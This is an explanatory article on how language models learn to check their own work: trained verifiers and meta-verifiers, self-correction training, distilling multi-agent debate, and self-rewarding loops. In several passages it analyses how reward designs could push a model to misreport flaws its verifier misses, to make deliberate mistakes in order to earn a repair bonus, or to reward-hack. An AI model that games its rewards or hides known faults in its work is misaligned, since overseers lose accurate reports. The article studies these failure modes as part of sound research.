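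Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues gave the critic its own network, CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as ChatGPT, so any misconception already in that checkpoint could persist in both. Contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of that code, so they knew at least one bug a good critique should mention. After training on these rankings, CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review the code.

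OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, contractors who read the objection agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Without critiques, a second contractor found a serious problem in only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to, and some objections may have persuaded contractors of problems that didn't exist. CriticGPT did invent bugs, but contractors who worked with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

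### DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier

People had to act on CriticGPT's comments. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, the generator criticises its own proofs and uses the criticism to repair them. The proofs are in ordinary language, which a formal proof checker can't check, so DeepSeek first had to build a separate verifier.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians mark a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. It then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a mark. The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the verifier's mark and the mathematician's.

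A verifier can earn the full reward even when its analysis is wrong. Suppose a proof leaves out a minor case and deserves 0.5. A verifier that overlooks the missing case but invents an error in the algebra can still give 0.5. To prevent this, mathematicians also marked the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used those marks to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark. When DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier had just trained on its scores, so some of the rise may come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes.

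Models reach the right verdict for the wrong reason often enough that their reasons are worth checking. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on advanced proofs, and the reasons they give, with experts' annotations. When a rejection counted only if the reason was also right, the share of flawed proofs that models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model in the comparison, rejected 55.8% of flawed proofs for the right reason. The open model gpt-oss-120b accepted more than 95% of valid proofs but properly rejected only 32% of flawed ones.

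### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

DeepSeek's generator could repair a proof once the verifier had pointed out the faults. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

R = F × (0.76 × P + 0.24 × A).

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. P is the verifier's mark for the proof. A is the score for the self-assessment. It is calculated by subtracting the distance between the generator's own mark and P from 1, then multiplying the result by the quality of the generator's analysis. The table gives the highest reward available in each case.

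| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's own mark | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A generator that produces a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits this and explains the faults well, and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. The generator's best strategy is therefore to find the faults in its proof, repair as many as possible before answering, and report the rest.

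However, the reward doesn't teach the generator to express degrees of doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of getting 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting 0. If the quality of the analysis is the same whichever score the generator claims, claiming 1 adds 0.144 to the expected reward, claiming 0.5 adds 0.12 and claiming 0 adds 0.096. Claiming 1 therefore earns the most, as it would if the chance were 99%.

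A more serious problem arises when the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1. If the generator detects the flaw and marks its own proof 0, it earns 0.76. If it fails to detect or report the flaw, it can earn 1. The formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so it penalises the generator for reporting flaws that the verifier misses. Such training can bring an internalised critic up to the verifier's level, but it also pushes the critic towards missing the same flaws.

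### How far the verifier stays outside

People set the initial standard by writing the marking rules and marking the first proofs and analyses. The verifier also has its own weights while the generator trains, which guards against growing leniency.

But the generator and verifier share a training history. DeepSeek trained them in several rounds. In each round, it trained the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined verification and generation skills. A misconception about, say, when the order of two limits can be swapped could therefore pass between them throughout training.

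This also makes the generator's overclaiming harder to attribute to a lack of skill. If the overconfident generator started from a verifier, as DeepSeek's procedure specifies, it had recently been able to find such flaws. Training on proofs may have eroded the skill, or the generator may have kept it but not applied it to a proof it had just written. DeepSeek didn't test which of these happened.

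The source of the labels changed as well. As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took people longer to find, so DeepSeek automated the marking:

1. The verifier writes many analyses of the same proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes several reviews, and a majority of them decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest mark that any analysis gave it, that mark becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

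In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. DeepSeek reports that the procedure's labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but gives no figures.

The reviews in step 2 protect against reports of faults that don't exist, but not against missed faults. Running many analyses helps with a fault that the verifier catches only occasionally, but, like repeated self-critique, it does little against a misconception that the verifier shares with the generator. Every analysis may then pass the proof, in which case the proof is labelled 1 and the next verifier is trained to accept the faulty step. The expert marks from the early rounds limit this only where they cover similar mistakes.

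### Results from the verifier and from experts

For some of the published results, DeepSeek's own verifier marked proofs for 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. It gave DeepSeek's new generator higher marks than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. That comparison favours the generator because it had trained on marks from the same line of verifiers.

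The verifier also marked the proofs in a test of self-correction on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The generator wrote a proof, assessed it and tried again, making up to eight attempts. The verifier's marks rose with the number of attempts, and the proofs the generator rated highest scored much better than average. This shows that the generator and the verifier agree, which the reward had trained them to do. It does not establish DeepSeek's conclusion that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones.

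Better evidence comes from a larger search whose results mathematicians graded. The generator worked without the separate verifier, writing 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then took the proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a new proof from each pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

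| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. Mathematicians who worked for DeepSeek did the marking, but their judgment did not come from the model's weights.

This is the strongest case for an internalised critic. Outside judgment was necessary only during training. Afterwards a single model wrote the proofs, found the faults, chose which proofs to keep and decided when to stop, all without an answer key, and people then confirmed most of the results. The original generator could not have done this because it tended to approve its own work.

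The results give less evidence about how often the critic accepts a wrong proof. DeepSeek reports that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the generator "typically" identified the real faults. But only four of the 24 problems were not fully solved, far too few to estimate a false acceptance rate. DeepSeek also ran the search with only one model. If it had repeated the search with the separate verifier as the critic, the difference between the two runs would have measured what was lost by internalising the critic.

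### Practising on real mistakes

Throughout training, DeepSeek's generator assessed the proofs it was producing at the time, and an earlier experiment at Google DeepMind shows why this matters. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to revise its answers without being told whether they were right. An answer checker supplied the reward during training but was not used in the test.

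The first attempt was to fine-tune the model on pairs of wrong and right answers from the original model. The fine-tuned model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes, but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made itself. In programming, a model trained on such pairs repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, close to the 60.6% repaired with the final method. But when it revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points, whereas the final method raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

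Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers avoids this mismatch, but the model learned to write the best first answer it could and then leave it unchanged. The final method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards a better second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would write. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, which is positive when a revision corrects a wrong answer and negative when it spoils a correct one.

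The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems.

| | First answers right | Right after revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Across the 500 problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong.

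Kumar and colleagues also tested whether voting would be a better use of the same computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote gained 7.4 points. Generating 16 first answers and revising each one once gained 10.5 points.

The bonus can make a wrong first answer more rewarding than a right one. It equals the improvement from the first answer to the second times a multiplier, and the recommended multiplier is above 1. With a multiplier of 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 (0 for the first answer, 1 for the second and a bonus of 2), while two right answers earn only 2. If training credits the first answer with the whole total, a model could learn to make mistakes in order to repair them. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the first answers also became more accurate, but a developer who uses such a bonus should track the accuracy of first answers as well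 as the gain.

### Training only the critic

Chen and colleagues found that training a model to solve problems brought no matching gain in its ability to check its own answers, but the reverse worked better. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own answers, using an answer key for the labels and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These models were never rewarded for solving problems, yet they solved about as many as models trained to solve them. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 38.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the same model trained to solve problems, and its solutions were about a quarter as long.

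The training also improved their checking of another model's work. The table gives the accuracy of their verdicts on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Parameters | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to check itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models also got better at checking another model's mistakes, so they seem to have learned something more general about checking mathematics than the quirks of their own errors. But the other model is a descendant of Qwen, so its mistakes may have been familiar, and at 7 billion parameters, training to answer did almost as well. The experiment also doesn't compare how often a model accepts its own errors with how often it accepts equally difficult errors by other models, so it doesn't show how much of the shared blind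 spot remained.

Models that alternated between training to solve problems and training to check their own solutions had average scores 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than models trained only to solve. Chen and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics, and used an answer key as the standard for correctness throughout.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) brings an answer key into training in another way. It builds on the observation that a model often can't find the gap in a solution alone but can when given a reference solution. One copy of the model criticises solutions using the reference, and training teaches another copy to write the same criticism without it. Both copies come from the same model, but the reference adds information that neither had, so the critic can improve on what the generator knew.

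The developer also has to decide how much of the conversation the critic sees during training. *FABSVer* (2026) describes one method that puts the check in a separate prompt and another that makes it a follow-up in the same conversation. A separate prompt keeps the critic more independent, but a follow-up lets training penalise wrong verdicts caused by the model's bias towards work in its own turn.

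### What a critic inside the model can see

The internalised critic described so far has learned from outside judgment, but it might also have information that no outside critic can get. A reviewer sees only the text of an answer, while the network that wrote it also computed activations, which may record whether a step came from reliable memory or a guess.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. Reasoning models often reach several provisional answers before they settle on one. The probes predicted which were right, with an AUROC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a passage of reasoning, before the model had written the answer,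 and 79% of the time at the end.

The models made poor use of this information. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident enough that an answer was right, the models used up to 24% fewer tokens and were just as accurate. The reduction came from ending needless checks on right answers, so it doesn't show that the models could have caught more of their wrong ones. Training the probes also required an answer key, and they didn't always work well on other kinds of problem. One trained on primary-school mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely better than chance.

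A model's activations can predict its errors without containing information that only the model has. Any capable model can recognise a hard question, so another model may predict the same errors just by reading the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama itself did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

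Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's, recorded while reading the question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about three-quarters of the questions or more, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. On questions that only one of the two models got right, predictions from the model's own activations were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

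This result makes sense if a network's activations reflect whether it has found a fact in memory, information that another network can't access. The probes read only the question, before the model has begun to solve the problem, so they may have less to find in mathematics. The result doesn't rule out private information that arises during the solution.

There is some evidence that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of an answer, before the answer had stated a result, predicted whether the result would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A simple classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641. But a language model fine-tuned to read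 the text did about as well as the probe across different questions, so a good enough outside reader could get most of the same information from the text. The activations still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

Models can also correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes at the start of models' reasoning. On primary-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected fewer than 6% of the mistakes. On 55% to 78% of the problems, depending on the model, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. An outside critic that read only the reasoning would have rejected these answers.

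The models rarely recovered this way from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues found such recoveries in under 2% of all ordinary problems, but in most of those problems the reasoning was right, so there was nothing to recover from. Their figures imply that the same three models recovered 7% to 11% of the time when the reasoning had gone wrong. That is still far below the rate for inserted mistakes, as one would expect if a model's own errors come from beliefs it would act on again.

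The researchers also found a direction in the activations that separates the silent recoveries from ordinary correct answers. Shifting Qwen3-4B's activations along this direction raised accuracy on problems with inserted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to just over 50%. The gains on ordinary problems were small, perhaps because many of those errors came from missing knowledge, which shifting the activations can't supply.

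Private information also complicates the advice to give a critic a new context. A fresh copy of the model computes much the same activations when it reads the same question, so it should keep the advantage on facts. But it has no trace of how the generator reached its answer unless the developer also gives it the reasoning, and then its view is no longer independent.

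## Distilling a debate into one model

A critic in a new context gives an answer one fresh review. A debate among several copies of a model scrutinises the answer more but takes several times as much compute as producing a single answer, so some developers train one model on the debates and then run only that model. What this model can learn depends on the kind of debate, and researchers use "debate" for two very different procedures.

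### Opponents and collaborators

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two models, which can be copies of each other, receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short arguments. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One can win only if the other loses. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalises this by giving the first debater a payoff of p and the second 1 − p, where p is the probability that the judge accepts the first debater's claim.

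In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but each debater gains by mentioning whatever damages the other's case. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

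"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A judge network could identify 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The researchers trained the judge beforehand and kept it fixed during the game. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them, which made the debates easier to judge than ordinary arguments.

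Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described a cooperative form of debate with no judge and no winner. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and updates its own, and this step can repeat for several rounds.

In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy misread the relation between rubies and emeralds and answered 225, while another correctly answered 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy corrected the rubies but not the emeralds and answered 560. A round later, it agreed on 595.

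Three copies of ChatGPT reached 85% accuracy on 100 primary-school mathematics problems after two rounds of debate, compared with 81% for a majority vote among three answers and 77% for a single answer. However, the debate used more responses than the vote. When Huang and colleagues later compared the two methods using nine responses each, voting did better.

If the debaters are copies of one model, neither procedure gives them independent errors. Suppose every copy has learned the wrong year for a treaty. Two opponents will probably both state that year, and neither will challenge it, even if it would gain by doing so. Cooperating copies will agree in the first round. Du and colleagues found that when many copies gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very difficult to persuade one of them to change it.

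Giving copies of a model opposed rewards can still expose errors that a copy could find but would otherwise have no reason to look for. Adversarial debate therefore gives the critic an independent incentive, and a human judge adds an independent standard and a critic that shares no weights with the debaters. Cooperating copies have independent views only in the first round, before they see each other's answers, and their only standard is agreement. In Du and colleagues' debates, the copies almost always ended up agreeing, and sometimes they confidently affirmed a wrong answer.

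### From five debaters to one model

Du and colleagues suggested distilling such debates back into the original model. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, tested this on a large scale, with cooperative debates as the source:

1. Five copies of one model, such as Qwen3-32B, answer a question and then revise their answers after reading the others' reasoning, for up to three rounds.
2. Another model compares each copy's final answer with the answer key, and the developers keep the reasoning that led to right answers. They give priority to cases where a copy made a mistake and corrected it after criticism.
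3. They train a single model, the student, on what remains.

The training takes three forms. In the simplest, the student learns to reproduce the reasoning and the final answer. In the second, a model picks up to three correct solutions to the same question, each using a different method, and the student learns from all of them. In the third, the developers train a scorer to rate individual steps of reasoning, giving higher ratings to steps that fit the debate's consensus. The student then writes its own solutions, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated ones more likely.

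The answer key is an independent standard that keeps a shared wrong answer from becoming a training target. But if all five copies get a question wrong, the student has no successful reasoning to learn from. The filter therefore removes the questions on which the copies most need an outside critic. Luo and colleagues don't report how many questions this affected. Their totals count exactly six pieces of reasoning for each of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, as if none had been removed.

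Across all experiments, distillation improved the single model by 4.8% on average, leaving it slightly below the full debate. Gains averaged 4–6% on the kind of task used in training and 1–3% on others. The reasoning clearly helped, because fine-tuning on GSM8K's final answers alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that benchmark from 88.2% to 81.4%.

In many of the cases behind this average, though, the student learned from a stronger model. Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51% to between 63% and 66% after it trained on debates among copies of Qwen3-32B, but a single copy's solutions might have produced much of that gain. A model internalises its own critics only when it learns from debates among copies of itself. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K after it trained on GSM8K solutions from three sources.

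| Form of distillation | Debates among copies of Qwen3-8B | Debates among copies of Qwen3-32B | Votes among copies of Qwen3-32B, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Reproducing the reasoning | 87.1% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| Several different solutions | 86.4% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Scoring each step | 88.4% | 89.1% | 88.6% |

Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from its own debates. The best result in the first column is about three more correct answers out of 1,319 questions. The model had little room to improve on GSM8K, but on a set of medical exam questions, where it started at 59.7%, training by step scores still added at most 0.2 points. The two forms that imitate the debaters' text lowered its accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons across both tests. Debates among copies of the larger model were also not clearly better training material than votes among separate answers.

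Luo and colleagues also report that distilled models check themselves more. A separate language model rated 100 solutions, and the score it gave for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07 with the third form of training. This score measures how much of the text looks like checking, not how many errors the model catches. In the paper's worked example of a debate, all five copies calculate the right answer from the start, so the student had no disagreement to learn from.

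### Training on agreement

AgentArk is relatively safe from shared errors because it uses an answer key, which two other methods don't use. One of them, *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for matching the answer a debate settled on. The model can earn 2 points for a match, 0.5 for the right format and up to 0.5 for brevity. The trained model then replaces its earlier version among the debaters, and the cycle can repeat.

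After one cycle, six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters improved by an average of 8.9 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K. They also scored 2.4 points higher than three-agent debates among the untrained models, so the training did more than reproduce the debates. A second cycle added little and often lowered accuracy. Here too, reinforcement learning worked better than imitating the debates. It raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy from 61.8% to 69.5%, while imitation lowered it to 58.3%.

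*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Three copies of a model debate for two rounds, and the researchers sort the final responses by whether they reached the majority's answer. In the most successful versions, training makes the model more likely to produce the majority's reasoning and less likely to produce the dissenters' reasoning.

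In debates between three copies of a two-billion-parameter model, training raised the rate of unanimous agreement on GSM8K problems from 13.4% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model answering alone went from 29.7% to 51.2% on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Training on debates beat training on votes without debate in six of eight comparisons.

Some of the improvement came from the model finishing its answers more often. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and the share of the smallest model's responses with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. Its accuracy on the science test GPQA rose from 0.5% to 16.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found that improvements persisted without the token limit, so finishing more answers can't explain all of the improvement.

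To see what agreement rewards do to a shared error, suppose a shop raises a price of €100 by 20% and then lowers it by 20%. The final price is €96. A model that treats the changes as cancelling out answers €100 in 80 of 100 attempts and €96 in the other 20. If three copies answer separately, €100 is the majority answer about 90% of the time and so becomes the target.

Under the reward from *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, a well-formatted response of 120 tokens then earns about 2.7 points if it gives the wrong answer, €100, and 0.7 if it gives the right one, €96, so training makes the wrong answer more common. MACA would also use the right solution as an example of what to avoid.

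Now suppose only 10 of 100 questions involve such a misconception. On the other 90, the model is right in 80% of attempts and its errors are random. Each question has two possible answers, and training raises the frequency of the model's usual answer from 80% to 95%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 90 ordinary questions | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the 10 misconception questions | 20% | 5% |
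| Overall accuracy | 74% | 86% |
| Three copies agree unanimously | 52% | 86% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, and a developer would probably call the training a success. Yet the model now almost never gives the right answer to the questions where it most needed correcting. Its copies agree unanimously at the same rate on both kinds of question, so a developer can't use that rate to detect the problem. Discussion could correct some of these answers if the copy with the right one persuades the others, but Srivastava and colleagues often saw the reverse. In 28% of debates among copies of a small Qwen model, at least one copy gave up its answer for another's wrong one without adding any new reasoning.

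Neither paper measured accuracy separately on questions the majority got wrong. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify existing biases. They also compared training on majority answers with training on the answer key and found similar results. On competition problems, groups of Llama models trained with one method reached 44.8% with majority answers and 48.6% with the key. On GSM8K, they reached 84.2% and 83.2%. Averages like these can be close even if training on majority answers makes the models worse on a minority of questions, as in the example.

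With an answer key, training can reward useful disagreement instead. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains critics that read three generators' answers and then write their own. The generators and critics share a frozen base model, and each has a small set of additional weights. Apart from a brevity bonus, a critic scores 2 if it is right when all the generators are wrong, 0 if it is right when they are all right, and −2 if it alone is wrong. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 41.9%.

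The scoring may matter less than it seems. For any one question, it subtracts the same amount from the reward of every answer the critic gives. In standard reinforcement learning, this changes how noisy training is but not what the critic learns on average. The critics may have improved mainly because they practised on the generators' answers and had their own answers marked against the key.

### Disagreement within one model's reasoning

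Reasoning models sometimes seem to debate with themselves, although no one trained them on debates. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) had models solve 8,262 problems and used another model to look for features of conversation in their reasoning. Questions followed by answers appeared 34.5 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, which didn't have the same reasoning training, even after allowing for length. Changes of perspective were also more common. For example, while rewriting a sentence, DeepSeek-R1 proposed adding "deep-seated" and then objected that this wasn't in the original.

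Kim and colleagues then tested whether such features affect accuracy. In an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found a direction in the activations associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Pushing the activations along this direction raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. It also made the model check its results and abandon failed attempts more often.

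In another experiment, they fine-tuned small models either on dialogues between several characters or on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. Both groups then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers and correct format. After 150 steps, a Llama model trained on dialogues reached 40% accuracy, while one trained on monologues reached about 18%. A Qwen model trained on dialogues also learned faster, but a version with no such fine-tuning eventually caught up. This experiment is better evidence than AgentArk's that a model can learn something useful from the form of a debate, because both groups had seen correct answers to the same problems.

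It is harder to tell whether these voices disagree with each other, and Kim and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether the reasoning represents several minds or one mind imagining a conversation. The source of an objection matters for catching errors. Here the same weights write both the objection and the reply, with the entire text in view, and one reward covers the final answer. Training gives no voice a separate reward when another is wrong, and no separate penalty for dropping a sound objection.

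Such an objection can still be useful. In Countdown, a model that stops to object will notice that its numbers add up to 31 instead of 32, because the sum can be checked regardless of who objects. But when a model questions a date it has misremembered, it can only check the date against the same memory. A developer could test a particular objection by asking the question again in many new contexts. The objection reflects a real alternative if the model sometimes reaches the objector's answer, and was probably only role-play if it never does.

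Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated a group's thinking more than people assigned to argue against the majority. A sincere dissenter has reasons that existed before the discussion and may keep pressing them after the others want to move on. A simulated sceptic resembles the assigned advocate, because the model generates its objections as it writes and can end the argument at any point.

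The comparison is limited, because people may respond to a dissenter's courage or sincerity in ways that models don't. Assigned criticism has also worked in models. To reduce copying, Srivastava and colleagues instructed each debater to state why its own answer might be wrong, find a flaw in two others' reasoning, and change its answer only if it could add a new step. Unjustified switches to wrong answers fell from 28% to 13%, and accuracy on GSM-Plus rose by an average of 3.7 points. These copies had been changing their answers too easily, and an assigned role can correct that even if it can't give a copy a different belief.

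Adversarial debate doesn't require assigned sides. In their proposal, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, which can be the same, and they forced one debater to lie only in experiments. An opponent in the proposed debate therefore objects because the objection seems likely to win. This gives it an incentive to persist that a critical voice within a single chain of reasoning lacks, though that incentive isn't sincerity in the human sense.

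### What distillation keeps and drops

The evidence is strongest that a student model inherits a habit of checking and reconsidering, which the dialogue experiments link to faster learning. The student can also learn several ways to solve a problem, since one form of AgentArk trains it on different solutions to the same question. Although MACA favours the majority, it increased the share of competition problems that a model solved at least once in 20 attempts by 22.4 points. So training on agreement didn't, on average, leave these models with fewer right answers to choose from, but there could still be losses like the one in the pricing example that the average doesn't show.

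Researchers have measured one loss directly. After MACA training, copies of a model agree unanimously more often, so a developer who runs several copies will see fewer dissenting answers. Most of the lost dissenting answers may have been wrong, but no one has counted how many were right.

Judging from how the methods work, distillation seems to remove a losing side that can keep objecting. In a debate, a copy with its own context can keep its answer for another round, and a developer can read its objection even if the majority wins. A distilled model writes one line of reasoning and ends it when it settles on an answer. Researchers could measure this loss by collecting questions on which a minority of copies started with the right answer, then comparing how often the debate and the distilled model reach that answer.

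The cooperative debates behind AgentArk, MACA and *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* had neither opposed rewards nor a separate judge, so these experiments can't show what a model loses when those are removed. Irving and colleagues' proposal is more relevant, because it includes both and also ends with a single model. They point out that after training, a debater can simply state its answer without a debate. Training would have penalised answers that an opponent could refute before a judge, which should make honest answers more common. But the user would receive the answer with no opponent who had a reason to object, even on a question unlike those in training. Whether the honesty learned from an opponent lasts without one is an empirical question. The digit experiment couldn't test it, because its debaters searched for their moves during each game and learned nothing that could carry over.

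## When the model's own judgment becomes its reward

MACA and *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* reward a model for matching an answer that its copies settled on together. A developer can also leave out the discussion and use the model's own judgment as the reward:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The same model judges them, either by scoring each one or by checking which answer it gave most often.
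3. Training makes the favoured answers more likely and the others less likely.
4. The updated model answers and judges the next questions.

By step 4 the judge has changed too, because it runs on the weights that training adjusted. The standard therefore changes along with the answers, and a rising score no longer shows that the answers are improving. To find out whether they are, the developer has to show early and late answers to a person or to a judge that hasn't changed, such as a saved copy of the first-round model.

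### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described the version that most later work builds on. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written the example scores, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had.

The loop then ran twice. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, using a written rubric that gave up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, then made the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

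As judged by GPT-4, the second version of the model beat the first on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. The standard the model used to judge answers also improved. The model agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time before the loop, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two, although the loop added no new examples of scoring. But the examples based on human rankings had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, a much larger gain than the loop produced.

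There were also warning signs. The average answer more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 may share the model's preference for long answers. However, the researchers' blind comparisons on 50 prompts gave results in the same direction as GPT-4's. Performance in mathematics improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the loop could lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure.

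Training uses only the ranking of the four answers, so a judge that only grows more lenient does limited damage. A judge whose preferences changed would produce different pairs. A judge that gave every answer full marks would produce none, because the method discards ties.

A successor, Meta-Rewarding, tries to keep the judge improving by giving the model a third role, grading its own judgments. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops being informative and encourages reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

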